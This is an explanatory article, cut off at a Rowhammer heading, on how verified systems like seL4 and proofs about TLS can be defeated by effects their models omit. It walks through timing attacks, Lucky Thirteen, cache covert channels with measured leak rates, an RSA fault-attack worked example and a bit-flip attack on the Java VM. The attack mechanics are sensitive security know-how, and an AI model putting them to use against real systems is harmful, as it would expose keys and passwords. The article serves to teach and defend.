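# Formally verified systems undermined by effects their models left out

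## What a proof about a computer system covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system does what its designers specified. Unlike a test, which runs a program on some inputs, a proof covers all of them. Researchers have verified compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels this way. However, their proofs apply to a mathematical description of the system, which leaves out much of what a physical computer does. For example, the computer takes longer to process some inputs than others, and its memory cells can disturb their neighbours. Researchers have used such effects to extract secrets from, or corrupt, the kinds of systems that verifiers aim to protect, without contradicting the theorems.

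The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control over the hardware, so one fault in it can defeat every other protection on the machine. A microkernel is a kernel made as small as possible. seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of C, and its main job is to isolate the programs that run on it from one another. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the central proof was completed on 29 July 2009. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, reports that the proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code. The carmaker NIO now ships the kernel in electric cars.

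### Model, specification, theorem and checker

A model is the mathematical description of the system, its machine and its surroundings. A specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. The theorem is that every behaviour the model allows conforms to the specification. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each line follows by the rules of logic. seL4's verifiers use Isabelle/HOL, which is designed so that only a small core of its code has to be correct.

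In practice, verifiers work with descriptions of a system at several levels of detail. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the levels for seL4. The highest is an abstract specification, which gives the effect of each request that a program can make to the kernel. Below it are a more detailed version with all the data structures, then the C code, then the binary file that the processor loads. The verifiers prove that each level refines the one above, which means that it does nothing the higher level forbids. The lowest level combines the binary with a formal account of what each ARM instruction does to registers and memory. Researchers had tested that account extensively against real processors, but no theorem proves that it matches them.

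Anyone who relies on a verified system therefore makes an inference in three steps:

1. The model satisfies the specification.
2. The real system behaves only as the model allows.
3. So the real system satisfies the specification.

Mathematics establishes only the first line. The second is a claim about the physical world, which people support with measurement, experience and trust in manufacturers. In *BP* (2018), Murray, who led the proof that seL4 protects confidentiality, and van Oorschot argue that a proof is a deductive statement about an abstraction, while the claim that a real system is secure is inductive and can be refuted by events. A successful attack on a verified system shows that the machine does not behave as the model describes, but the theorem about the model still holds.

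In formal verification, the trusted base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for the theorem to hold for the real system. It includes the specification, the proof checker, any unverified code, and the match between the model and the machine.

### Three kinds of omission

A model can leave out something an attacker can observe, most often how long an operation takes. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof by Khakpour, Schwarz and Dam that the instructions of ARMv7 processors do not leak information from one process to another. The model behind that proof describes how an instruction changes registers, memory and a few other documented items, but not how long the instruction takes. The proof therefore does not rule out leaks through timing, which most real attackers can measure.

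A model can leave out part of a machine's state. The standard example is the cache, a small, fast memory where the processor keeps copies of recently used data. Its contents depend on what earlier programs did, and Klein and colleagues concede that their machine model of seL4's hardware covers little of this. A plainer case in seL4 involved the exclusive monitor, a record that ARM processors keep to help a program tell whether anyone has interfered between its reading a memory location and writing to it. The kernel never used this record, so the verifiers left it out of their hardware model, and the kernel did not clear it when switching between programs. One program could conceivably set the record and another test it, passing a message that the kernel was meant to block.

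In late 2012 the verifiers had written that their theorem could not rule out a problem of this kind. Their example was a future port of seL4 to a machine with extra registers that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found the exclusive monitor on the platform they had already verified. The team then set out to prove, using a fuller model of the ARM instructions, that no similar state remained.

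Finally, a model may lack a transition, a change that the real machine can make and the model's machine cannot. In nearly every model of memory, a cell keeps its value until an instruction writes to it. In Rowhammer, repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in a neighbouring row that no instruction has written to. Klein and colleagues found a milder example on a development board, which delivered interrupts (signals that devices send to get a response from the processor) after the kernel had switched them off. In the model, such interrupts never occur, so the code for handling them never runs and should be removed. This gap was easy to fix, at least in principle, by adding the misbehaviour to the model and proving that the kernel handles it, but someone has to observe the misbehaviour first.

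### Which properties survive

Some of these omissions do more damage than others. Let M be the set of runs that the model allows, R the set of runs of the real machine, and P the set of all runs in which nothing forbidden happens. The theorem is that M ⊆ P. If the machine behaves only as the model allows, then R ⊆ M, and so R ⊆ P. This reasoning applies to safety properties, such as "no program writes to another program's memory without permission", because one can judge each run separately. A safety property proved for the model therefore still holds if the real machine does fewer things than the model allows.

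Noninterference is a secrecy property: what one party may observe does not depend on another party's secrets. No single run can show whether it holds, because checking it requires comparing what the observer would see if the secret were different. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, therefore treat it as a property of sets of runs, and they give an example of how it can be lost when a system's choices are narrowed. Suppose a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its set of possible outputs is 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A second system that always outputs the secret bit has only runs that were possible in the first, but it reveals the secret every time.

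The seL4 team faced this difficulty in going from their specification to their code. If a specification lets the kernel set a variable to either 0 or 1, code that sets it according to someone else's secret still satisfies the specification. The team removed from the specification every such choice whose outcome another program could see, and proved a version of noninterference that carries over to the code.

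That repair doesn't help when the model leaves out something an observer can see. Comparing a real run with the model's runs requires first stripping out whatever the model cannot express. Suppose a program prints "done" after one millisecond if a secret bit is 0 and after two milliseconds if it is 1. Without their durations, the two runs are identical. The stripped behaviour matches the model, and noninterference holds in the model, but anyone who can time the program can read the bit. A safety property about the contents of memory still holds despite this omission. A missing transition is worse, because a run in which a bit flips without being written is not in M even after stripping, so safety properties can fail as well as secrecy.

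### Failures of other kinds

A verified system can also fail for reasons unrelated to omitted physics. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in more than eight months of searching IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that replicate data across several servers. None of the bugs were in the verified protocols.

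Eleven of the sixteen bugs were in unverified code, the thin layer that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's layer, for example, was written as if a single call to the operating system would always return a client's entire request, and the server crashed when a call returned only part of one. Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two were in the specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require that a request take effect only once, so a duplicated network packet could cause behavior that users would consider a bug but that the theorem allowed.

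A proof checker cannot detect an error in the specification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of tools for verifying zero-knowledge proof systems, counts the statement of a theorem as part of the trusted base because a misstated theorem passes the checker "while establishing nothing". Verifiers can address each of these weaknesses by proving further properties of a specification to see whether it means what they intended, verifying or testing the remaining code, and running a second, independent checker. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. An omission from the model can remain after all of this work. Even if the specification is right, all the code is verified and the checker is sound, the machine can still do something that nobody can express in the model's terms.

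Chapar's protocol was designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat packets. One can call this mismatch a bug in the connecting code or a transition missing from the model of the network. The border between the two is not perfectly clear, and the choice matters little here.

### What seL4's verifiers take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions. Two of them are that parts of the kernel's code are correct: about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, and about 1,200 lines that run once at boot. The verifiers no longer need to trust the compiler on platforms where a separate tool has checked the binary against the C code.

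They also assume that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. Klein and colleagues note that even the best theorem will not help if the processor and memory are melting. Heiser adds that nothing guarantees that a given chip implements its instruction set correctly, and that if someone can make the hardware misbehave, by irradiation or Rowhammer, "all bets are off".

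The proof also leaves out the workings of the caches and of the translation buffer, which stores recent translations of memory addresses. The verifiers assume that the kernel's routines for managing them have no effect on its behaviour, which is true if the kernel uses them correctly. A flaw reported in 2026 showed that it had not always done so. A program could ask for cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped, so its address led nowhere. The kernel did not check for this, and the resulting fault could crash the whole system. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* reports that the flaw was present in all previous versions and affected verified configurations for 32-bit ARM. Klein and colleagues had concluded from their proof that the kernel can never crash as long as their assumptions hold. The flaw does not contradict that conclusion, because it violated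 the assumption about cache management.

The verifiers proved that the kernel correctly uses virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own view of memory, to keep programs apart. Virtual memory also affects how the kernel reaches its own memory. For this, the verifiers worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet and then proved that it meets them, but the proof checker did not ensure that they had found every condition. The Foundation acknowledges that readers have to trust the team to have done so.

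Network cards, disks and graphics chips can use direct memory access to write to memory without going through the processor, and could overwrite the seL4 kernel this way. The proof requires that these devices be absent or well behaved, so their drivers need verification too. Some hardware restricts which memory a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel takes it into account.

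The last assumption, which applies only to the proof of confidentiality, is that the hardware model captures every relevant channel through which information could flow. The Foundation comments, "We know this not to be the case." The model leaves out timing, for example, so the assumption is false on every machine, whereas the others might be false only on particular machines. The Foundation holds that the theorem is still valid for the channels in the model. The proof of integrity, the property that programs change only what they have authority to change, does not depend on this assumption, which is consistent with the difference between safety and secrecy.

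The list still applies despite considerable progress. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed seL4's confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors, under the published assumptions. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), from November, still excludes timing channels and still assumes correct hardware and a correct boot. Work is under way on time protection, which isolates programs from each other's effects on timing. Proofs about other software can leave out timing too. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes cryptographic code whose proofs AI agents largely wrote. The programmers took care to write the code so that its timing would not reveal keys, but they verified only that it computes the right results.

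### Assumptions as a gain and as fine print

The Foundation sees an exhaustive list of assumptions as a benefit rather than a limitation, because people can examine a few specific things instead of trusting thousands of lines of code. Gerwin Klein, who led the original proof, told programmers in 2009 that the proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and left attackers and reviewers with the rest.

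Experience with the seL4 kernel supports this. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, over more than 15 years of testing and use. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. A 2026 release followed an audit of those parts, to which the AI company Anthropic contributed a number of reports.

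Murray and van Oorschot accept much of this but are still uneasy. They compare the assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. In February 2018, a Google search returned over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ disclaimed any such guarantee. Even specialists find the fine print difficult. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main theorem well enough to teach it.

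Their more original complaint is about what they call the side effects of proof. Verifiers change the code or restrict how people may use the system to make a proof possible, and these changes need not be the ones that stop attacks. Some only make the system slower or less convenient. Others may do harm. Their example is a scheduler that the seL4 team introduced to prove the absence of one class of leaks, and which might have opened leaks through timing. Because the model leaves out some attacks, changes that would stop those attacks don't help the proof, so the work of proving gives nobody a reason to make those changes.

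Murray and van Oorschot call proof a brittle form of assurance. For example, seL4's confidentiality theorem holds only if the system switches off all device interrupts except the timer's. Many builders would accept a leak through interrupts as long as memory stayed isolated. Memory very probably would stay isolated, but the theorem doesn't cover systems with those interrupts on, and nobody had proved the weaker theorem that these builders need. More generally, when one of a proof's many assumptions fails, Murray and van Oorschot expect some of the guarantee to remain, but they know of no way to measure how much.

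The two positions differ less than they seem to, and which one fits depends on how specific the assumption is. To check the assumption that the boot code is correct, a reviewer has to examine 1,200 lines. Checking that the hardware works means examining an entire processor and its memory, most of it undocumented, and the reviewer would not learn from the assumption that repeated reads might flip a nearby bit. An explicit list of assumptions helps most with the doubts its writers could articulate.

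How much a discovery counts against a proof depends on what the verifiers had proved, what their model omitted, what someone then demonstrated, and whether the demonstration affected the verified artefact itself or only others of its class. The exclusive monitor left a gap in the confidentiality that the theorem covered, and it did so in the verified kernel on its verified platform, but Murray and van Oorschot describe signalling through it only as conceivable. They also discuss Rowhammer, whose bit flips have been shown experimentally in ordinary memory chips. A verified kernel running on such chips is exposed too, but they name no verified system that anyone had broken this way.

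## Leaks through time, from 1973 to the seL4 confidentiality proof

seL4's verifiers openly leave timing out of their confidentiality proof, though it has worried computer scientists since at least 1973. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program on private data so that it cannot pass the data to anyone except its caller. For example, a customer might run someone else's tax program on his own accounts and suspect that its author would like to see them. Lampson thought of six ways the program could leak data and sorted them into three groups. It could write to storage that another program reads later, hide data in a legitimate output such as its bill, or use a covert channel, his term for a channel not intended for communication at all. For instance, it could alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while an accomplice on the same machine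 watched how fast the machine responded. Lampson held that the operating system would have to list every covert channel and block each one, and he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all.

The vocabulary has shifted since. A covert channel is now any forbidden path that a sender uses deliberately, and a side channel is one that reveals a secret unintentionally. Either can be a storage channel or a timing channel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, defines a storage channel as one that carries data through an explicit part of the machine's state, such as a register or a scheduling queue. A timing channel carries data through the timing of events. The border between storage and timing channels is blurred. For example, a program may be able to infer where another program left the disk's arm without using a clock, only from which of two disk reads finishes first.

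The first proposed remedies dealt better with storage than with time. In 1975 Steven Lipner suggested letting each program see only a virtual time that depends on its own activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he was unsure that this was possible, since users also have a sense of time outside the system, and he expected closing timing channels to reduce performance unreasonably. For storage, he relied partly on a rule that gives each new file the classification of the most secret file its creator has read, but Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that this rule can itself create a channel.

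Programmers soon demonstrated this kind of leak on the Multics operating system. Multicians, a website of recollections about the system, describes how a program could signal to a less privileged one by affecting how long the machine took to fetch pages of memory. For short messages, this was about as fast as e-mail. Multics had a rule against writing secret data to less secret files, but the rule didn't stop the leak because the program wrote no such file.

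### How a duration reveals a secret

A program might check an 8-byte password by comparing the guess with the stored password one byte at a time and returning "no" at the first mismatch. Its specification is that it returns "yes" exactly when all eight bytes match, and a verifier could easily prove that it does. Someone who can see only the program's output may need up to 256^8 guesses, about 1.8 × 10^19, to find the password.

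An attacker who can time the answers starts with the first byte and tries all 256 values. The program stops after one comparison if the value is wrong but makes a second if it is right, so the right value takes slightly longer. The attacker keeps that value and moves to the next byte, so he needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses. Noise may force him to repeat each guess many times, but even a thousand repetitions leave the total near two million. A safer program compares all eight bytes every time. Both programs satisfy the specification, so a proof of functional correctness does not rule out the less safe one.

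In 1996 Paul Kocher applied the same idea to cryptographic keys. Several systems, including RSA, compute y^x mod n, where x is the secret key. A common method goes through the bits of x in order, squaring a running result for each bit and also multiplying it by y if the bit is 1. The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved. Kocher's attacker knows many values of y and how long the whole computation took for each. Once he has the first few bits of x, he can calculate the running result for each y and predict how long the next multiplication by y would take. He then subtracts the predicted times from the measured ones. The remaining times become less spread out if the next bit is 1, because the machine did perform that multiplication, and more spread out if it is 0. The attacker recovers the key bit by bit this way, and his work grows roughly with the length of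 the key instead of exponentially.

Caches create a leak even when a program executes the same instructions every time. Fast software for the AES cipher once relied on table lookups, and in the first round each lookup position was a message byte combined with a key byte by exclusive-or (XOR). A table entry already in the cache arrives sooner than one fetched from main memory. Daniel Bernstein used this in 2005 to recover a complete AES key from a server's response times. Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer (2006) filled the cache with their own data, let the victim encrypt something, then timed reading their data back. Slow reads showed which parts of the cache the victim had used. On a typical machine, each part held 16 table entries, so knowing which part was used revealed four of the eight bits of a position and, if the message was known, four bits of a key byte. Lookups in the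 second round revealed the remaining bits. Osvik and his colleagues recovered the key to an encrypted Linux disk partition after 65 milliseconds of measurement.

Cryptographers respond to these attacks by writing constant-time code, in which branches, memory addresses and variable-duration instructions do not depend on secrets. The code's running time may still vary for other reasons.

### The TLS proof and Lucky Thirteen

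The TLS protocol protects most web traffic. In *Tag Size Does Matter* (2011), Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved that TLS's main method of encrypting data was secure under stated conditions.

In that method, the sender computes a tag from the message, a secret key and 13 bytes of header, so that the receiver can detect forgeries. The sender appends the tag to the message, adds padding to fill the last 16-byte block, and encrypts the message, tag and padding. Valid padding is one byte of value 0, two bytes of value 1, three of value 2, and so on. The receiver decrypts, checks and removes the padding, and then checks the tag, so it can reject a message for bad padding or for a bad tag.

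The theorem concerns a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and tries to tell which it was. He may also submit ciphertexts for decryption. Paterson and his colleagues showed that he can do hardly better than guess unless he breaks the cipher or the tag function. They required sufficiently long tags, because they found that with tags shortened to 80 bits, an attacker could tell an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO". They also required that the receiver not reveal why it rejects a message. Their mathematical description of decryption has one exit for bad padding and another for a bad tag, and both return the same symbol. The description leaves out how long decryption takes. In the text, however, they refer to uniform error reporting "both in terms of timing and the actual message returned", and warn that their results may not hold without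 it.

This condition was there because Serge Vaudenay had shown in 2002 that anyone who learns whether the padding was valid can decrypt messages. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) traces the weakness to the order of operations in TLS, which should have applied authentication after encryption. In 2003 Brice Canvel and colleagues learned whether padding was valid by timing OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS software, which skipped the tag check when the padding was bad. Later versions of the standard called for checking the tag anyway, as if the message had no padding. This left a small timing difference, which according to the standard was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

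In early 2012, Shrimpton gave a talk on the proof. *A long answer to the simple question, "Is TLS provably secure?"* (2012) reports that he answered yes, with three caveats, the first being that it depends on having the right model.

A year later AlFardan and Paterson, in *Lucky Thirteen*, exploited the difference. Paterson had also worked on the proof. Their attack depends on how the tag function, HMAC with SHA-1, handles inputs of different lengths. It runs an inner function four times for inputs of up to 55 bytes and five times for inputs of 56 to 119 bytes. The attacker takes an encrypted block that he wants to read and puts it at the end of a forged message that decrypts to 64 bytes. By altering the block before it, he can XOR any mask he likes onto the last decrypted block. The receiver then rejects the message in one of three ways:

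- If the padding is invalid, the receiver assumes there is none. It sets aside 20 bytes as the tag and adds the 13-byte header to the other 44, which makes 57 bytes and five runs.
- If the padding is a single valid byte, 43 bytes remain. With the header that makes 56, so again five runs.
- If the padding is two or more valid bytes, at most 42 remain. With the header that makes at most 55, so four runs.

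A slightly faster rejection therefore means that the last block probably ended in two bytes of value 1. XORing those with the mask gives the last two bytes of the secret block. The attacker needs at most 2^16 = 65,536 masks to find these two bytes, and at most 256 for each of the other 14. The 13 in the title is the length of the header in bytes. This length puts the boundary between four and five runs where the attacker needs it.

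One run takes 500 to 1,000 processor cycles, less than a microsecond, so the attacker has to repeat each measurement. TLS also ends the session after every rejection, so the victim must send the same secret, such as a password or cookie, in many sessions. AlFardan and Paterson, working from the same local network as an OpenSSL server, recovered an unknown byte next to a known one in 93% of trials with 32,768 sessions, and every time with 65,536. They estimated that recovering a whole unknown block would take 2^23 sessions, about 8.4 million, and some 64 hours, but they did not run this attack. DTLS, a relative of TLS used for calls and games, need not end the session after an error. Against DTLS, they recovered two unknown bytes with 93% success in about 524,000 trials. They judged on their website that the attacks on TLS, in their current form, posed no significant danger to ordinary users.

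The attack worked because the condition about hiding the reason for rejection failed. The cipher and the tag function remained intact, and the tags were long enough. AlFardan and Paterson made clear that they had limited where the 2011 theorem applies, not contradicted it. But none of the TLS programs they examined handled decryption completely correctly, so for a time the theorem applied to none of them.

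Many of the programmers had followed the standard, which acknowledged that a timing difference remained but judged it too small to matter. Another team found the same difference independently and thought it too small to measure over a network. Nobody could have checked these judgements against the proof, because it treats two rejections as identical and does not represent a gap of a few hundred cycles.

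In *Partially Specified Channels*, Patton and Shrimpton (2018) were more cautious with TLS 1.3, the protocol's successor. They let the attacker decide the details that the standard leaves open and found that security depends crucially on some of them.

### The seL4 information-flow theorem

In May 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented the original confidentiality theorem for seL4 in *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, at the same conference where AlFardan and Paterson presented their attack. The theorem covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code.

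The theorem applies to a machine divided into partitions, groups of programs that the kernel keeps apart. A policy lists which partitions may send information to which. For example, a policy might let data flow from a partition that handles the internet to one that filters out malware, and from the filter to one that holds a company's work, but not directly from the internet partition to the work partition. Intransitive noninterference is noninterference for policies of this kind, where permission to send information from A to B and from B to C does not imply permission to send it directly from A to C.

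To state the version that the team proved, take two states of the system, s and t, and a partition p. Let sources(n, s, p) be the partitions that the policy allows to influence p over the next n steps from s. Then:

*If s and t agree on the scheduler's state and on everything that the partitions in sources(n, s, p) can read, then after n steps from each, they agree on everything that p can read.*

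The two states can differ only in partitions that have no permission to influence p. Since p ends up the same in both cases, no information about the contents of those partitions has reached it. Programs in p are allowed to find out that another partition has run, because the kernel follows a fixed, public schedule. The team reduced the theorem to a condition on single steps and checked it for each operation of the kernel. The work took 21 months and uncovered channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel destroys an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so a program deleting its own permission could find out whether another partition still held one. The team closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of every permission that crosses between partitions.

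Murray and colleagues describe the theorem as enforcing confidentiality on "storage channels and logical time". Storage channels include memory, processor registers and the kernel's own records. Logical time is the order of events and the count of timer ticks. The model has no clock, only an endless list that shows whether a timer interrupt has arrived each time the kernel checks. Partitions may know their place in that list. Everything a partition does between one tick and the next counts as a single step, however much of its turn the work takes.

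The team stated this limit in the introduction and again in the threat model. They also named timing channels that "certainly exist" in seL4, through shared caches and devices. The scheduler created another, because a partition could make a request to the kernel just before its turn ended. The kernel does not accept interrupts while it works, so the next partition would start late. The team knew several ways to reduce these leaks, but every one reduces performance, so they left the choice to the builders of each system. They doubted that anyone could eliminate timing channels on modern commercial hardware.

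### Measured leaks on seL4

Murray then worked with Cock, Ge and colleagues on *The Last Mile* (2014), which measured the timing leaks that the theorem left out. They ran seL4 on six processors released between 2005 and 2012 and collected about 2,000 hours of observations.

In the main experiment, two programs share a processor core but no memory. The sender touches a chosen number of cache lines, the small blocks in which a cache holds data, and this pushes out the receiver's data. During its next turn, the receiver works through its own data and counts how many lines it gets through. It gets through fewer when the sender has displaced more of its data. The receiver needs no separate clock, because a helper program can detect from the count when each turn ends, so the kernel's regular switching between programs serves as the clock.

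The team recorded how often each count followed each choice by the sender, and used this to calculate how much information the channel could carry. On the Exynos4412, a Samsung chip, each observation carried about 7 bits. At 333 observations per second, the channel could carry roughly 2,400 bits per second.

Cock and colleagues also tested two countermeasures. Instruction-based scheduling ends a program's turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so the program can't use the switching as a clock. This helps only if the program has no other clock. With cache colouring, each program's memory maps to a separate part of the main cache, and the kernel empties the smaller caches between turns. The table gives the leak rates they measured, in bits per second.

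| Processor | Released | No countermeasure | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.MX31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550 | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| i.MX6 | 2011 | 2,100 | no figure | 12 |
| Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Limited sampling can make a small channel appear where none exists, so the team simulated 1,000 channels of zero capacity for comparison. Every result for cache colouring exceeded what sampling error alone produced, but the 9.5 bits per second on the Intel chip did not.

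Both countermeasures worked worst on the more complex processors. Under instruction-based scheduling on the Exynos4412, the receiver should have got through exactly 10,000 lines per turn, but the processor delivered the signal to stop slightly late, and the delay depended on how much of the cache the sender had used. With cache colouring, part of the remaining leak came from the translation buffer. Emptying that buffer too reduced the rate from 27 to 25 bits per second, and the team could not find the source of the rest. At that rate a program could in theory leak a 1,024-bit key in just over 40 seconds. The team also found a previously unreported channel on the AM3358, whose cycle counter seems to skip a cycle when the processor wrongly predicts a branch. Another program could use this to receive 1,100 bits per second.

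Cock and colleagues also repeated the simplest form of Lucky Thirteen, in which the attacker tries to tell two encrypted messages apart, against a DTLS server running on seL4. With the vulnerable version of OpenSSL, one observation from a neighbouring machine was almost always enough. From Oregon, 12,000 kilometres from the server in Sydney, an attacker with a single observation was right more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With OpenSSL's repaired, supposedly constant-time version, a nearby attacker was still right 62% of the time. When the operating system instead held back each reply from the vulnerable version until a set moment, the attacker's success rate fell to 57%, and replies were 6% faster than with the repaired version.

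These experiments are not equivalent to stealing a secret from an seL4 system. In the cache experiment, the sender leaked data deliberately, and an honest program would probably reveal less. One of the six processors was Intel's, whereas the theorem applied to ARM. Even so, the rates without countermeasures were high on every processor. At 2,400 bits per second, a malicious program would need less than half a second to send a 1,024-bit key across a boundary that the policy forbids it to cross.

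### Whether the theorem was refuted

None of this refutes the theorem, since the seL4 team never claimed that it covered timing. They had named the shared cache as a leak before any of them published a measurement of it. Murray and colleagues list three ways a security proof can fail in practice: the reasoning is wrong, the assumptions are unrealistic, or the property is weaker than people thought. Lucky Thirteen is an example of an unrealistic assumption. With seL4, the main danger was that readers would think the property was stronger than it was, and the developers tried to prevent this. In *Stop the Leaks!*, for example, Heiser (2018) put the words "SPATIAL ISOLATION ONLY!" beside a diagram of the proofs.

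Because the model leaves out timing, the theorem's guarantees about memory do not all hold on the real machine. In the cache experiment, the receiver counts its own progress and stores the count in its own memory, which turns a difference in timing into a difference in storage. The theorem is about the contents of a partition's memory, yet on the real machine, two runs that differ only in the sender's secret leave different numbers there. This cannot happen in the model, because the team assumed that a program's behaviour depends only on the registers and memory it can read. Under that assumption, a displaced cache line cannot affect how far the program gets before its turn ends.

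This also narrows the group of attackers the theorem covers. Murray and colleagues say it rules out leaks to programs "without access to timing sources". The receiver in the cache experiment had no timer or network connection, only the kernel's regular switching and a second program to watch the count. A builder would have to remove even these for the theorem to apply to a program.

The proof was still valuable because it revealed storage channels that experts had overlooked, and such channels can carry data quickly and without noise. Measurement could not have replaced the proof, since even 2,000 hours of observation can rule out only leaks above a certain rate, on the processors tested and by the methods tried. *Time Protection* (2018) treats spatial isolation as a solved problem, citing the seL4 proofs, but treats isolation in time as unsolved.

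## Induced faults and Rowhammer, from 1997

Unlike a timing leak, a hardware fault changes the computation itself. Engineers long treated such faults as a reliability problem. From 1997 on, researchers showed that attackers can exploit them, and later that attackers can cause them with ordinary software.

Proofs of correct execution usually proceed by induction over a program's steps. The verifier chooses an invariant, a condition that should hold at every moment, such as "no program can write to the kernel's memory". He shows that it holds at the start and that every step in the model preserves it, so it always holds. Suppose a stray particle flips a bit after step 1,000 and makes the invariant false. Even if the processor carries out every later instruction perfectly, that one fault voids the guarantee for the rest of the run, because the proof covers only steps that begin in a state where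 the invariant holds.

### A secret key from one faulty signature

In 1997, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* how much a single error can reveal. In the RSA system, the signature on a message x is S = x^d mod N, where d is secret and N is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone can check the signature by using the public exponent e to confirm that S^e mod N equals x. Anyone who can factor N can calculate d.

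Most software computes the signature modulo p and modulo q separately. It then combines the two results using the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the only number below N with those two remainders. This is about four times faster than computing S directly.

Take p = 11 and q = 13, so N = 143, with public exponent 7 and message 5. The secret exponent is 103.

1. The signature is 4 modulo 11 and 8 modulo 13. The only number below 143 with these remainders is 125, the correct signature.
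2. Suppose a fault changes the 8 to a 9, which differs from it in one bit. The remainders 4 and 9 combine to 48, and the signer releases that.
3. The attacker checks the signature and gets 48^7 mod 143 = 126 instead of 5.
4. He subtracts the message, 126 − 5 = 121, and computes the greatest common divisor of 121 and 143. It is 11, one of the secret primes.

The attack works because the faulty signature is still correct modulo 11, so 126 and 5 differ by a multiple of 11 but not of 13. Any error that affects only one of the two halves will do. Computing a greatest common divisor is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. The journal version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), credits this form of the attack to Arjen Lenstra. Their own version also needed a correct signature on the same message. The difference between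 the correct and faulty signatures, 125 − 48 = 77, also shares the factor 11 with 143.

A proof that the signing code returns x^d mod N for every message would not help here, because the proof's model has no step in which an 8 becomes a 9. Boneh and colleagues recommended that the signer check each signature before releasing it. In the example, the signer would get 126 instead of 5 and withhold the signature. The signer doesn't need to know what kind of fault occurred, but a second fault could disable the check.

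Boneh and colleagues stressed that their attacks were theoretical. In 2002 Christian Aumüller and colleagues carried out the RSA attack on a smartcard, using voltage spikes. Keegan Ryan and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had recovered 189 private keys just by collecting faulty signatures that servers had sent by accident.

### Breaking out of a type-safe virtual machine

A Java virtual machine can run untrusted programs in the same memory as trusted code. It keeps them apart by using types, which record what kind of data each location holds. Before running a program, it checks that the program uses all data according to its type. Researchers had proved the type system sound, in part with machine-checked proofs, which means that a program that passes the check can never treat one type of data as another, so it can never make up an address and write there. Govindavajhala and Appel (2003)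 pointed out in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* that all these proofs assume the computer executes its instructions faithfully.

The researchers wrote a program that passes the check and then waits for a memory error. It uses two types of object, A and B, with the same layout except that one field holds an integer in A and a pointer in B.

1. The program fills memory with B objects and a single A object, and sets almost every pointer to the address of the A object.
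2. It reads these pointers again and again until one has changed, which means that a bit has flipped.
3. It follows the damaged pointer and reads a field that should contain a pointer to a B object. Because the address is wrong, it reads from a different place, which very probably contains a pointer to the A object.
4. The program now has two pointers to the same object, one typed A and the other typed B. Through the first it stores any integer it likes, and through the second it uses that integer as an address. It can then write anywhere in the virtual machine's memory and take control.

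On IBM's virtual machine, the attack could exploit about 70% of single-bit flips in the program's own memory. Govindavajhala and Appel also flipped bits at random across a computer's entire memory. In 3,032 trials the program took over the virtual machine 998 times, or 33%, close to the 32% they had calculated. Most of the other flips missed the program's data and did no visible harm. They then opened a computer and heated its memory chips to between 80 and 100 °C with a 50-watt lamp. The attack took about a minute, and its success rate over around 15 trials was close to the 71% they had predicted.

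Neither IBM nor Sun had verified its virtual machine, but the attack, which worked on both, did not rely on a bug in either. A verified virtual machine on the same hardware would have been just as exposed. The attacker's main difficulty was getting a memory error. Without a lamp to heat the memory, he might have to wait months for a cosmic ray to flip a bit on a given desktop computer.

### How Rowhammer flips bits

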